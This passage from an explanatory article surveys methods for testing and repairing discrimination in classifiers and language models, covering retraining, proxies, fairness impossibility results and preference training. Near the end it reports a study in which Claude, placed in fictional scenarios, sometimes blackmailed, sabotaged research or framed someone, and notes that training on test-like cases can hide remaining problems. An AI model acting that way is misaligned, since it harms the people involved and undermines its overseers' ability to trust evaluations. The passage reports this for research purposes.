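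The labels are at least as plausible a cause. If an engineer adds thousands of instances labelled "no", a network can reduce its errors by predicting "no" more often. If the added pairs keep the network's own labels, they would preserve the discrimination. Akash and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the added instances, but their results for simple programs offer a hint. They replaced each program with a decision tree trained on data that included the altered records. In four of the six cases, the tree had exactly as many discriminatory instances as the program it replaced. For the hiring program, the number rose from 2,250 to 2,430. The trees reproduced the decisions of five programs with at least 99% accuracy, so they had apparently learned the discrimination too.

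Bad labels could do more damage when more instances are added. In the Census Income training file, about 7,800 of the 32,561 people (24%) have high incomes. If an engineer added 65,000 instances, all labelled "no", that share would drop to 8%. LIMI found the most instances, about 66,000 and 74,000, on two of the three networks that later collapsed. The third had about 38,000, fewer than several networks that survived. Akash and colleagues do not say how many of the instances they added, so this is only weak evidence that quantity mattered. On Bank Marketing, LIMI found about 3,100 to 3,500 instances per network and all eight networks still failed, which suggests that the labels or the strange inputs were responsible.

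The networks' design may have made them prone to collapse. The three Census Income networks that collapsed have six, seven and eleven layers, while most of the others have three or four. Deep networks with few units per layer can get stuck during training and return the same output for every input, even when the data is sound. Akash and colleagues, like Zhang and Wang, report no control network retrained on only the original data, so any further training might have caused the collapses.

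Differences in how discrimination was counted explain much of the gap between ExpGA's 97% and the later results, and they cast doubt on the smaller increases in the 2026 study. They cannot explain the ruined networks, or why ADF's instances removed 79% of the discrimination in one laboratory and 17% in another. To find the cause, a team could take one network and one set of instances, vary only the labels and the number of instances added, and measure the result on real records not used in the search.

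## What can remain unfair in a model that passes its tests?

A retrained network can pass a discrimination test and still be unfair to groups the test doesn't cover, or in ways its measure doesn't detect.

### Groups that no test examined

TestSGD skips any group that makes up less than a set share of the training records, normally 5%. Zhang and Wang varied this threshold on two networks and recorded which group had the highest score each time.

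| Minimum share | Law School: worst group | Score | COMPAS: worst group | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Black men | 16.3 | Hispanic or other-race men aged 40 or over | 62.4 |
| 5% | Asian or Black men | 15.0 | Hispanic or other-race men aged 40 or over | 62.4 |
| 10% | Asian or white men | 1.0 | Hispanic or other-race men aged 20 or over | 43.9 |
| 20% | Asian or white men | 0.9 | No group examined | None |
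| 50% | Men of "other race" | 0.3 | No group examined | None |

A tester who set the threshold at 10% would conclude that the Law School network treats everyone almost alike, but at 5% the same network has a 15-point gap. On COMPAS, a threshold of 20% left nothing to examine, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence of no discrimination.

Some of these entries look like errors. African American men made up 42.5% of the COMPAS records that Zhou and colleagues used, so a 20% threshold should not exclude every group. Men of "other race" are also very unlikely to be half of all law students. The program may apply the threshold differently from the written definition.

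Lowering the threshold adds little computing time. On COMPAS, going from 10% to 1% raised the number of rule sets from 1,180 to 2,063 and the running time from 11 minutes to 20. The shortage of records for tiny groups is a harder problem. Zhang and Wang suggest that lawmakers should probably decide what threshold is reasonable. No threshold helps with a trait that the dataset doesn't record, such as disability in most credit data.

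### Can repairing one group harm another?

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), Chen, Sarro and colleagues applied eleven repair methods to one protected attribute at a time and measured how fairness changed for another. They used five datasets, four kinds of model and three measures of group fairness. On average, fairness for the other attribute got worse in 57.5% of the combinations, and in 29.1% the decline was statistically significant and large.

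This can happen with one of the methods, reject option classification. It changes the predictions the model is least sure about, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. If the engineer is repairing a gap between men and women, many of the uncertain cases will be white women and non-white men, who each belong to one advantaged group and one disadvantaged group. The following invented figures assume 100 applicants of each kind.

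| Loans approved, before → after | White | Non-white | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 60% → 60% | 50% → 40% | 55% → 50% |
| Women | 50% → 60% | 40% → 40% | 45% → 50% |
| Both sexes | 55% → 60% | 45% → 40% | 50% → 50% |

The repair closes the 10-point gap in approval rates between men and women, but widens the gap between white and non-white applicants from 10 points to 20. Non-white women, who had the lowest approval rate, are approved no more often than before.

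Fair-SMOTE, the method most like retraining on test results, did worst. It generates synthetic records to balance the training data, and it reduced fairness on the attribute it was not balancing in 88.3% of the combinations. Balancing the records by sex can leave them more unbalanced by race.

Chen and colleagues expected less harm where the same people are advantaged on both attributes, and found a correlation of −0.64 in that direction across ten tasks. I would treat this only as a hint, because the attributes in these datasets are almost unrelated, and two medical datasets with nearly the same correlation between attributes had different rates of harm (64% to 74% in one and 49% to 52% in the other).

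Repairing both attributes together can be safer, depending on the method. Reweighting the records by combinations of attributes narrowed the largest gap between combined groups in 90% of cases, compared with 56.7% for Fair-SMOTE and 6.7% for reject option classification.

Side effects can also be helpful. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one kind of bias in language models reduced other kinds in some cases and increased them in others. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), training a language model to reduce gender bias also reduced biases that the training had not covered. Because side effects can go either way, an engineer has to repeat the whole search after a repair.

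### Proxies

A network that makes no use of race can still refuse one racial group more often, because a proxy such as a postcode carries much of the same information. Suppose 1,000 purple and 1,000 green applicants have the same finances, but most purple applicants live in the north of the city and most green ones in the south. In the past, loan officers approved 70% of purple applicants and 30% of green ones, wherever they lived. To remove the bias, an engineer copies every record, changes the race in the copy and keeps the loan officer's decision as the label.

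| Loans approved in the training file | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purple applicants, original records | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Green applicants, original records | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Applicants of either race, with flipped copies | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |

A network that learned the more common decision for each race from the original records would approve every purple applicant and refuse every green one. Once the training data includes the flipped copies, race no longer predicts the label but postcode does, so the network approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. Changing an applicant's race never changes its decision, so it passes a test for individual discrimination. Yet it approves 80% of the real purple applicants and 20% of the green ones.

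The repair reduced the gap from 100 points to 60, but retraining on discriminatory instances can't reduce it further because there are none left. TestSGD would find the remaining gap because it compares rates. However, it requires each applicant's race, so a lender that had deleted the race column as a precaution could not run the test.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also makes the point that a rule for assigning risk scores can still be biased if it doesn't use a person's group.

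A lender could drop the postcode, but other proxies are harder to give up. In the Law School data, Du and Chen estimate that race affects scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, more than any other feature. Admissions offices use those scores to predict how students will do. Removing them might narrow the gap between racial groups but would discard information about individual students, so someone has to judge whether to remove them.

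### When the records are biased

The labels in the lending example are the officers' decisions, so the network's accuracy is the share of those decisions it reproduces. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 green applicants would have repaid a loan, and the officers approved 300 of those 500 and nobody else. A network that copies the officers exactly is 100% accurate on green applicants. A network that approves all 500 good borrowers disagrees with the officers 200 times, so its measured accuracy is 80%.

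When choosing a repair, Zhang and Wang looked for the lowest group fairness score they could reach without losing accuracy. If the labels are biased, engineers who follow that rule can reject the changes that would correct the bias.

Labels based on events can be biased too, like the arrest records in COMPAS. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 former prisoners in each of two districts reoffend. The police arrest 300 of these reoffenders in the heavily patrolled district and 200 in the other. A network that predicts every arrest correctly makes no errors according to the records, so it passes any test that compares error rates between the districts. But it identifies 75% of the reoffenders in the first district and 50% in the second. The group fairness score shows a 10-point gap between the districts, but not its cause.

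A program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care had a similar flaw. Du and Chen mention it as an example of bias. The program's developers trained it to predict medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

Checking that a model treats similar people alike doesn't solve the problem. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) points out that consistent treatment can perpetuate inequality if the features or the measure of similarity reflect past bias. Better labels would help more, but they can be hard to get. For instance, a lender could use repayment as the label instead of its officers' decisions, but it knows who repaid only among the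 people it approved.

### Measures that cannot all be satisfied

Even with perfect records, a network usually can't satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated African American defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Defenders replied that a given score meant the same probability of rearrest for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues show that both sides could be right. They define three conditions for a risk score:

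- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, 30% are later arrested.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who are later arrested have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who are not arrested have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts every case perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people who are later arrested. A score can come close to meeting all three only if one of those situations nearly holds. The proof applies to any way of producing scores, so it covers human judges as well as networks. When the base rates are equal, giving everyone a score equal to that rate satisfies all three conditions, but the score is then useless for telling people apart.

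Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved a related result for yes-or-no predictions, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, TPR the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as high risk, and FPR the share of other people whom it wrongly rates as high risk. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates must differ. Here is an invented example.

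| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk ratings that prove correct | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Others wrongly rated high risk | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

In both groups, 80% of high-risk ratings are correct, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high risk in group A as in group B. An engineer could equalise these false positive rates by wrongly rating another 120 people in group B as high risk, but this levelling down would leave only half of group B's high-risk ratings correct. If the engineer instead lowered group A's false positive rate to group B's 5% and kept 80% of group A's high-risk ratings correct, the model would identify only 100 of group A's 500 reoffenders.

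TestSGD's group fairness score is 30 points here, because the tool rates 50% of group A and 20% of group B as high risk. A perfect predictor would have the same score, so a repair that brought it to zero would have to introduce mistakes. Those mistakes may be justified if the recorded difference in reoffending comes from biased policing. If the difference is real, the repair will rate some dangerous people as low risk or some harmless people as high risk.

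Calibration alone is also a weak guarantee. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how a score can appear calibrated while leaving out useful information, and relates this to redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose 40% of the applicants from a district would repay, and the lender gives all of them a score of 40% without looking at their incomes. The score is calibrated for the district, but if the lender requires a higher score for a loan, it turns down even the residents who could easily repay.

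### Do individual and group fairness improve together?

One reply to these examples is that the measures often improve together in practice. Xiao and colleagues found that retraining on individual cases generated by LIMI also narrowed gaps between groups on almost every dataset.

This is most likely when the groups have similar unprotected features. If purple and green applicants were spread evenly across the city, a network that ignored race would approve both groups at the same rate, even if it relied heavily on postcodes. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a theorem that treating similar individuals similarly guarantees similar rates for two groups only if the Wasserstein distance between their features is small. This distance measures, roughly, how much one group's features would have to change to match the other's.

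The measures also tend to improve together when a network uses race directly against a group that already has lower incomes, because ending that use removes part of the gap in outcomes between groups. But if the network had been favouring that group to compensate for its lower incomes, ending the direct use of race would widen the gap.

Repairs based on group rates can create new individual discrimination. Suppose a lender equalises its approval rates by requiring a score of 0.6 from purple applicants and 0.4 from green ones. The lender then refuses a purple applicant who scores 0.5 but approves a green applicant with the same score. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes a compromise that requires similar treatment of similar people only within each group, which leaves room to adjust the rates between groups.

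Xu and Strohmer (*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, 2024) work out conditions under which the most accurate predictions with equal group rates also treat similar individuals similarly. They criticise adding random noise to pursue individual fairness, because the noise blurs real differences in qualifications. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (*Stairway to Fairness*, 2025) tested recommender systems on three datasets and found that recommendations could be very fair to groups but very unfair to individuals.

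Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two ideals don't conflict in principle and that the apparent conflict comes from applying the measures bluntly. The lending example gives this view some support. Someone who believes that past discrimination lowered green applicants' scores could say that a green applicant with 0.4 is similar to a purple one with 0.6, and that the different cut-offs treat them alike. But engineers still have to define "similar" for the program, and different definitions will lead to different repairs.

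### Attributes that stay encoded

A network may stop acting on an attribute in a test and still contain information about it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) gave an early demonstration using word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language software represents words. Earlier repairs had removed the numerical direction that separates "he" from "she", so that "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he". But "nurse" remained close to "receptionist" and other words with a female stereotype. A simple classifier could still tell from the repaired numbers which words had originally leaned male or female, with 89% accuracy after one repair and 97% after another.

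*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that process images and text. Removing one direction barely reduced how accurately a classifier could predict the protected attribute. Removing five reduced it substantially, usually with little effect on other attributes, but removing ten also damaged those.

Engineers may want to keep a model's information about groups. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), edits to a language model reduced gender and racial bias by 6% to 34% without making it worse at recognising names, a task that requires some knowledge of the groups that use them. The same approach increased bias concerning education by 75.5%. Changing a model's instructions may alter its underlying associations even less. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) reports that giving language models a persona changed the tone of their answers but left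 most of their stereotyped word associations unchanged.

In a lending network, hidden information can cause harm when the lender changes its policy. Suppose the network scores a man at 1.2 and an otherwise identical woman at 0.5. Both scores are above the cut-off of zero, so both applicants get the loan and the pair passes the test. If the lender later raises the cut-off to 1, it will refuse only the woman. The earlier test result then no longer holds, even though the network has not been retrained.

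### How many answers can one person get?

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures discrimination in another way, using the network's scores instead of its labels. It takes one person's record, varies only the protected attributes, and records the probability the network gives each version. It then divides the range from 0% to 100% into 20 bands of five points and counts how many bands the probabilities fall into. A count of 1 means the protected attributes make almost no difference, while a count of 20 means the probabilities for otherwise identical people cover the whole range.

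Their program, HyFair, uses a solver to find a record for which two versions differ by more than five points, then searches for records with higher counts. On twelve Census Income networks, the highest counts averaged between 16.5 and 20. On six Bank Marketing networks, they were between 6 and 9. These worst cases can be rare. In one Census Income network, the search found about 2,245 records with differing answers, but only about four reached the maximum of 19. Some of the altered records may also describe unrealistic people.

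Akash and colleagues left two other Bank Marketing networks out of the search because their solver had certified both as fair. But Fairify, an older tool they ran for comparison, found discriminatory instances in both networks. Akash and colleagues don't explain the contradiction, so there is some reason to doubt these certificates.

They then retrained the 18 remaining networks on the cases they had found and repeated the search. The number of cases fell in 12 networks and rose in 6. The highest count fell in only 4, stayed the same in 8 and rose in 6. In one Bank Marketing network, the number of cases fell from 1,608 to 264, but the highest count rose from 6 to 9. A tester who counted only the cases would consider this repair successful, even though the worst-affected person could now receive more widely varying answers.

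These networks stayed more accurate than a constant answer would be, so they had not collapsed into giving the same answer every time. Akash and colleagues believe that retraining creates new weak spots, which another round of testing would have to find. Rules that made the original network decline to answer in risky cases worked better, giving the lowest maximum count in 67% of the comparisons.

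## Does the method carry over to text classifiers and large language models?

Engineers were repairing text classifiers by adding examples before most of the tools for tabular data existed. One early case was a network that scored comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. It gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

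In the test file, 9.6% of the comments are toxic. If the training file has the same share of toxic comments, about 370 (58%) of its 640 comments containing "gay" are toxic. With so few harmless examples of the word, a network can reduce its errors by treating the word as a sign of toxicity.

### Adding harmless uses of a word

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and looked for those that toxic comments used disproportionately. For each of these, they added non-toxic sentences containing the term until its share of toxic examples matched that of the whole file. Going by the figures above, "gay" needed about 3,200 extra sentences, more than two-thirds of the 4,620 they added in total. They balanced short and long comments separately, because toxic comments tend to be short.

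The new sentences came from Wikipedia articles, which Dixon and colleagues assumed to be non-toxic. They checked 1,000 examples and confirmed the label for 99.5%. In TestSGD, the labels come from the faulty network itself.

The experiment also had a control, which the TestSGD and ADF experiments lacked. Dixon and colleagues trained ten networks on the original data, ten with the 4,620 identity sentences added, and ten with 4,620 random sentences from Wikipedia articles added. If extra data of any kind would have reduced the bias, the third set would have improved too.

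To measure bias, they put identity terms into templates such as "I hate all [term]", which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term t, they calculated the false positive rate FPRₜ, the share of non-toxic sentences that the network wrongly flags. They then added up the distances from the overall rate:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over all the terms.

They did the same for false negatives, the toxic sentences that the network misses. The table also gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

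| Measure | Original data | Random sentences added | Identity sentences added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive differences | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negative differences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on the templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

With 51 terms, the sum for one network cannot exceed 51, so these totals probably cover all ten copies. If so, the false positive rate for a term differed from the overall rate by an average of 14.5 percentage points before the repair and 10.4 points afterwards. This 29% reduction is modest compared with many later claims, but the random sentences produced no reduction, so the benefit came from the choice of sentences.

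The effect of the remaining bias depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes every comment above some score, it will delete harmless comments from people who write about being gay. If moderators check comments before publishing them, starting with the highest scores, the same bias could get those harmless comments published sooner.

The method also depends on a hand-picked list of words for its test sentences. Dixon and colleagues note that words such as "white" and "black" are especially difficult because they have many unrelated uses. A follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), replaced the templates with real comments, including 450,000 labeled with the identities they mention.

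### Generating pairs of sentences

A tester can also look for discriminatory pairs in text. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of classifiers that label "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. One of their repairs penalizes any difference, during training, between the outputs for a comment and for a copy with the identity term swapped. The penalty only requires the two outputs to match, so nobody has to choose a label for the copy.

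Ma, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models*, used metamorphic testing, a standard technique from software engineering. The tester doesn't know the correct output for an input, but does know how the output should behave when the input changes. Here, the output should stay the same when a sentence mentions a different group. They found thousands of discriminatory inputs in commercial models. Their repair provides a certified guarantee of fairness by smoothing the models' predictions, so it is not evidence about retraining.

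*ASTRAEA* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2022) does provide such evidence. The tool generates sentences from a grammar, a set of rules with slots for different words. One rule produces both "The CEO feels enraged" and "The cleaner feels enraged". Google's sentiment analyser, which rates the emotion in a text, scored the first sentence −0.7 (negative) and the second 0.6 (positive). Astraea first fills the slots at random, then makes more use of the words that occur most often in failed tests. Across 18 language programs, 18% of about 573,000 test cases failed.

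Google's analyser failed 12% of Astraea's test cases, compared with 0.5% of those that Ma, Wang and Liu generated. Astraea's grammar may produce harder sentences, or Google may have changed its service between the two studies.

Soremekun and colleagues then retrained a sentiment classifier on the original data plus generated sentences. The grammar makes labelling easy because each generated sentence contains a known emotion word. A sentence with "excited" is positive whether it describes a CEO or a cleaner. Adding sentences equal to 1% of the training data reduced the number of failed tests by 43% and lowered accuracy from 87% to 86.2%. Adding 5% reduced the number of failed tests by 93% and lowered accuracy to 84.8%.

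They also tested retrained classifiers on sentences from Winogender, a separate dataset with different sentence structures, after inserting the five words that had caused the most failures. Retraining with 5% added data reduced failures by only 50%, and with 10% by only 66%. Much of the improvement disappeared when the sentences changed, although the words were the same. The experiment doesn't show what happens with occupations or groups outside the worst five or ten. ADF's retraining on toxic comments also left many new discriminatory cases unrepaired.

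### What changes with a large language model?

A large language model is a network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to answer requests. It usually produces free text, which makes discrimination harder to define and measure.

Two answers can give the same advice in different words, or read equally well while one encourages a person to ask for promotion and the other recommends patience. A tester can force the model to answer yes or no, as many benchmarks do, but Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that this misses differences that appear only in longer answers. A person or another model has to read those answers and judge whether the differences matter.

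Sometimes the answers should differ. A person's sex may be essential to a medical question, though it is irrelevant to a question about a spreadsheet. Demir and colleagues therefore sort pairs of prompts by whether they need equivalent answers, need different answers, or allow either. They acknowledge that people can reasonably dispute these labels.

Small changes in wording can also reveal bias that a direct question does not. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, asked a Llama model whether farmers or politicians have uglier children, and it declined to answer. When they added an instruction before the question to assume that both groups were in identical circumstances, it answered "Farmers." *GenFair* (2025) reports that its generated tests found fairness violations in GPT-4.0 and Llama 3.0 that traditional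 methods missed.

Training a large model again from scratch is usually too expensive for a repair of this kind. Engineers instead use fine-tuning, which continues training from the current weights on a much smaller set of prompts and answers. In preference training, they supply two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better. Some methods train the model directly on these pairs. Others first train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the first is

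1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training the reward model widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly.

### One CV under two names

Suppose a model recommends interviewing Greg Baker but rejects Jamal Baker, whose CV is otherwise identical. To make fine-tuning examples, an engineer could pair both versions of the prompt with the same answer, such as a recommendation to interview. To make preference pairs, the engineer would mark the recommendation as better than the rejection for both CVs. Using only Jamal's examples could teach the model to favour candidates called Jamal.

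As with the loan applicants, the failed test does not show which answer was right. One way to avoid choosing is to remove the name and train the model to give both named versions the answer it gives the anonymous one. Demir and colleagues object that this relies on the anonymous answer being good. The training can also penalise harmless differences, such as the choice of "he" or "she".

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows how to build preference data from hiring cases. The researchers used 200 cases, each with a female and a male name, to make 400 pairs. A language model ranked the options according to a written set of principles, and the higher-ranked option became the preferred answer. The researchers then altered labels to introduce measured amounts of gender bias, trained reward models on them, and used those models to choose training answers for other models. The procedure an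 engineer uses to repair a model can therefore also spread bias if the preferences are biased.

### Fine-tuning on questions from a bias test

Salimian and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning makes models less likely to endorse stereotypes. They took 385 training questions and another 385 test questions from BiasAsker, a set of 8,978 questions that compare social groups. They produced six variants of each question, for example by reversing the order of the groups or adding an academic-sounding introduction. With the originals, this made 2,695 training prompts.

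Each prompt came with a stock answer. For yes-or-no questions it was "No.", for choices between two groups "I can't answer that.", and for questions beginning with "why" it was "It's not fair to say that." To preserve the models' general knowledge, Salimian and colleagues added the same number of ordinary factual questions. They used all the sampled prompts, including those a model already answered safely. They compared fine-tuning with putting seven example answers in the prompt.

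| Model | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, examples in prompt | Safe answers, fine-tuned | Score on ordinary questions, original → fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 54.7% | 40.8% | 88.9% | 54.3 → 53.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 76.0% | 68.8% | 88.8% | 53.2 → 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 8 billion weights | 54.9% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 45.8 → 44.4 |

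Fine-tuning clearly worked on this test, while examples in the prompt made both Llama models worse. But the new questions used the same three templates and six kinds of variation as the training questions. A model could do well by learning to give a stock answer whenever a question compares two groups. The ordinary questions in the training file avoid such comparisons, so they would not counteract this. The scores in the table don't show whether the models can still answer a legitimate question, such as whether women live longer than men on average.

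The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model gave safe answers to 61.0% of the questions about age, but to more than 97% of those about gender, race or religion. BiasAsker's attributes include being balder, so a model that said old people are balder than young people would count as biased, although the statement is true. Some of the apparent failures on age may therefore be correct answers, and training a model to avoid them would make it less useful.

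### Training on pairs and testing on other benchmarks

Demir and colleagues used tests that differed more from the training data. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male), and trained models on pairs that call for equivalent answers. They tested the models on separate benchmarks, including DiscrimEval, which asks for yes-or-no decisions about people. Three language models also judged longer answers to prompts from the team's own dataset, checking whether the answers gave the same advice, assumed the same ability and kept a consistent tone, and whether they included irrelevant comments about race or gender.

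The researchers started with a small version of Qwen, a Chinese language model, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts that did not refer to people. The fine-tuned model treated the groups similarly but was not very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and learns to favour those with high rewards, made it more helpful and more biased. After 1,000 training steps, this version had the largest gap on DiscrimEval and the lowest scores from the judges.

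The reward model was part of the cause. Demir and colleagues gave it identical answers and changed only the person described in the prompt. It tended to give higher scores when that person was white or a man. A language model trained on such scores can learn to answer different groups differently, even if nobody intended that.

They tried four repairs. The simplest, response matching, makes the model predict similar next words for both versions of a prompt. It did well on the yes-or-no benchmark but much worse in longer answers, which began alike and then became less similar. A second repair averages the rewards that an answer gets under both prompts. It reduced stereotypes, but the model added whole paragraphs of unwanted comments about race and gender, perhaps because the reward model scored them highly under both prompts.

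The third repair compares average rewards. If answers to the two prompts have average rewards μ and μ′, the training penalty is

½(μ − μ′)².

This is zero when the average scores match. But a reward model is trained only to compare answers to the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. If answers for a woman average 6 and answers for a man average 7, the man's answers may be better, or the reward model may add a point whenever the prompt mentions a man.

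The fourth repair removes this ambiguity. It rewrites the man's answers to refer to a woman and scores them under the woman's prompt. If they now average 6, the two sets of answers are equally good by the reward model's standard. If they average 6.6, the gap of 0.6 is real and training can reduce it. The repair also makes the same comparison under the man's prompt. The judges gave this version the best scores, and its remaining faults were mostly unnecessary comments and disclaimers.

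All four repairs slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but none prevented it. The penalty could also cause levelling down, because it lowers the higher average reward as well as raising the lower one. Demir and colleagues found that helpfulness stayed about the same, but they measured it on prompts that mentioned no race or gender. Measuring helpfulness separately for each group would show whether the better-served group had started to receive worse answers.

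### Bias in realistic hiring prompts

A test can also make a model seem fairer than it is if the prompts are too simple. Earlier studies had suggested that instructing a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias from its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions failed when they added details a real employer might include, such as company names, descriptions of company culture from public careers pages, and demands to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups. The models included the commercial systems GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

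Karvonen and Marks's own repair changes the model's internal numbers along directions associated with race and gender, without an instruction or fine-tuning. They identified these directions using a simple artificial dataset, yet in the realistic prompts the remaining bias was typically below 1% and never above 2.5%. This is better evidence of transfer than a test on new versions of the training prompts would be, although their test still concerned hiring. An engineer who instead fine-tunes a model on pairs of plain CVs would need to repeat the test with similarly realistic prompts.

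### Overt and covert bias

Testing with pairs of names also misses bias that other clues can trigger. Bias is overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names a group, and covert when the prompt only hints at the group, for example through dialect. A model might treat Greg and Jamal alike and still rate an applicant lower if their covering letter contains features of African American English.

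Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method in which linguists ask people to listen to the same message in two accents and judge the speakers. With a language model, the researcher supplies text in African American English or Standard American English and measures which words the model uses to describe the writer. According to Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, the models with preference training appeared to have the strongest covert biases. But these were finished models that may have differed in many other ways, so the comparison could not show that preference training caused the difference.

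Barnhart and colleagues trained models themselves so that they could compare them before and after. For a trait t, such as "lazy", they calculated the average of

log [p(t given African American English) / p(t given Standard American English)]

over many pairs of texts with the same meaning. If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.002 after the first text and 0.001 after the second, the result is log 2, or about 0.69. Zero means that dialect makes no difference. To measure overt bias, they named the racial group in the prompt instead.

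Three kinds of preference training on Llama 3, with data that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, hardly changed the general pattern of covert associations. Overt associations changed more. Training for three times as long, using other preference datasets and starting from a different model, Mistral, did not change the conclusion. Translating 74,806 training examples into African American English shifted the associations further towards that dialect but left the overall pattern in place.

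Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. It also associated less prestigious jobs more strongly with African American English in one set of texts, where the two dialects' messages did not have the same meaning. Meta's own version of Llama 3, which had undergone much more training, made associations that varied less from trait to trait, but it linked almost all the traits with Standard American English.

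These results support the claim that covert bias is harder to change than overt bias, but they don't show that training removed overt bias. When Barnhart and colleagues named the race, the five traits that each model most associated with African Americans were still unfavourable on average.

Barnhart and colleagues also used preference data that did not target dialect, so their experiment measures the dialect bias that remains after general safety training. It does not show what training on failed dialect tests could achieve. They adjusted only a small set of added weights, and their models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models could behave differently. Still, an engineer cannot assume that a repair based on names or explicit racial terms will carry over to dialect.

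### Training on cases that resemble the test

Kutasov and Jermyn, of the AI company Anthropic, and their colleagues studied transfer in the company's language model, Claude (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). They studied misbehaviour in general, not discrimination. Their tests put the model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

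Kutasov and colleagues first trained an older version, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 situations similar to those in the test, in which the model behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. They consider such training risky because it makes the test less able to detect a problem that remains elsewhere.

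Training worked better with examples unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material brought the rate of misbehaviour as low as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples had, and the model also did better on a separate audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

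To run the corresponding experiment for discrimination, researchers would train a model to explain when a person's race or sex is relevant to a decision and when it isn't. They would then test it on decisions, dialects and groups that were not in the training examples.

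## Can the same test results repair a network with a guarantee?

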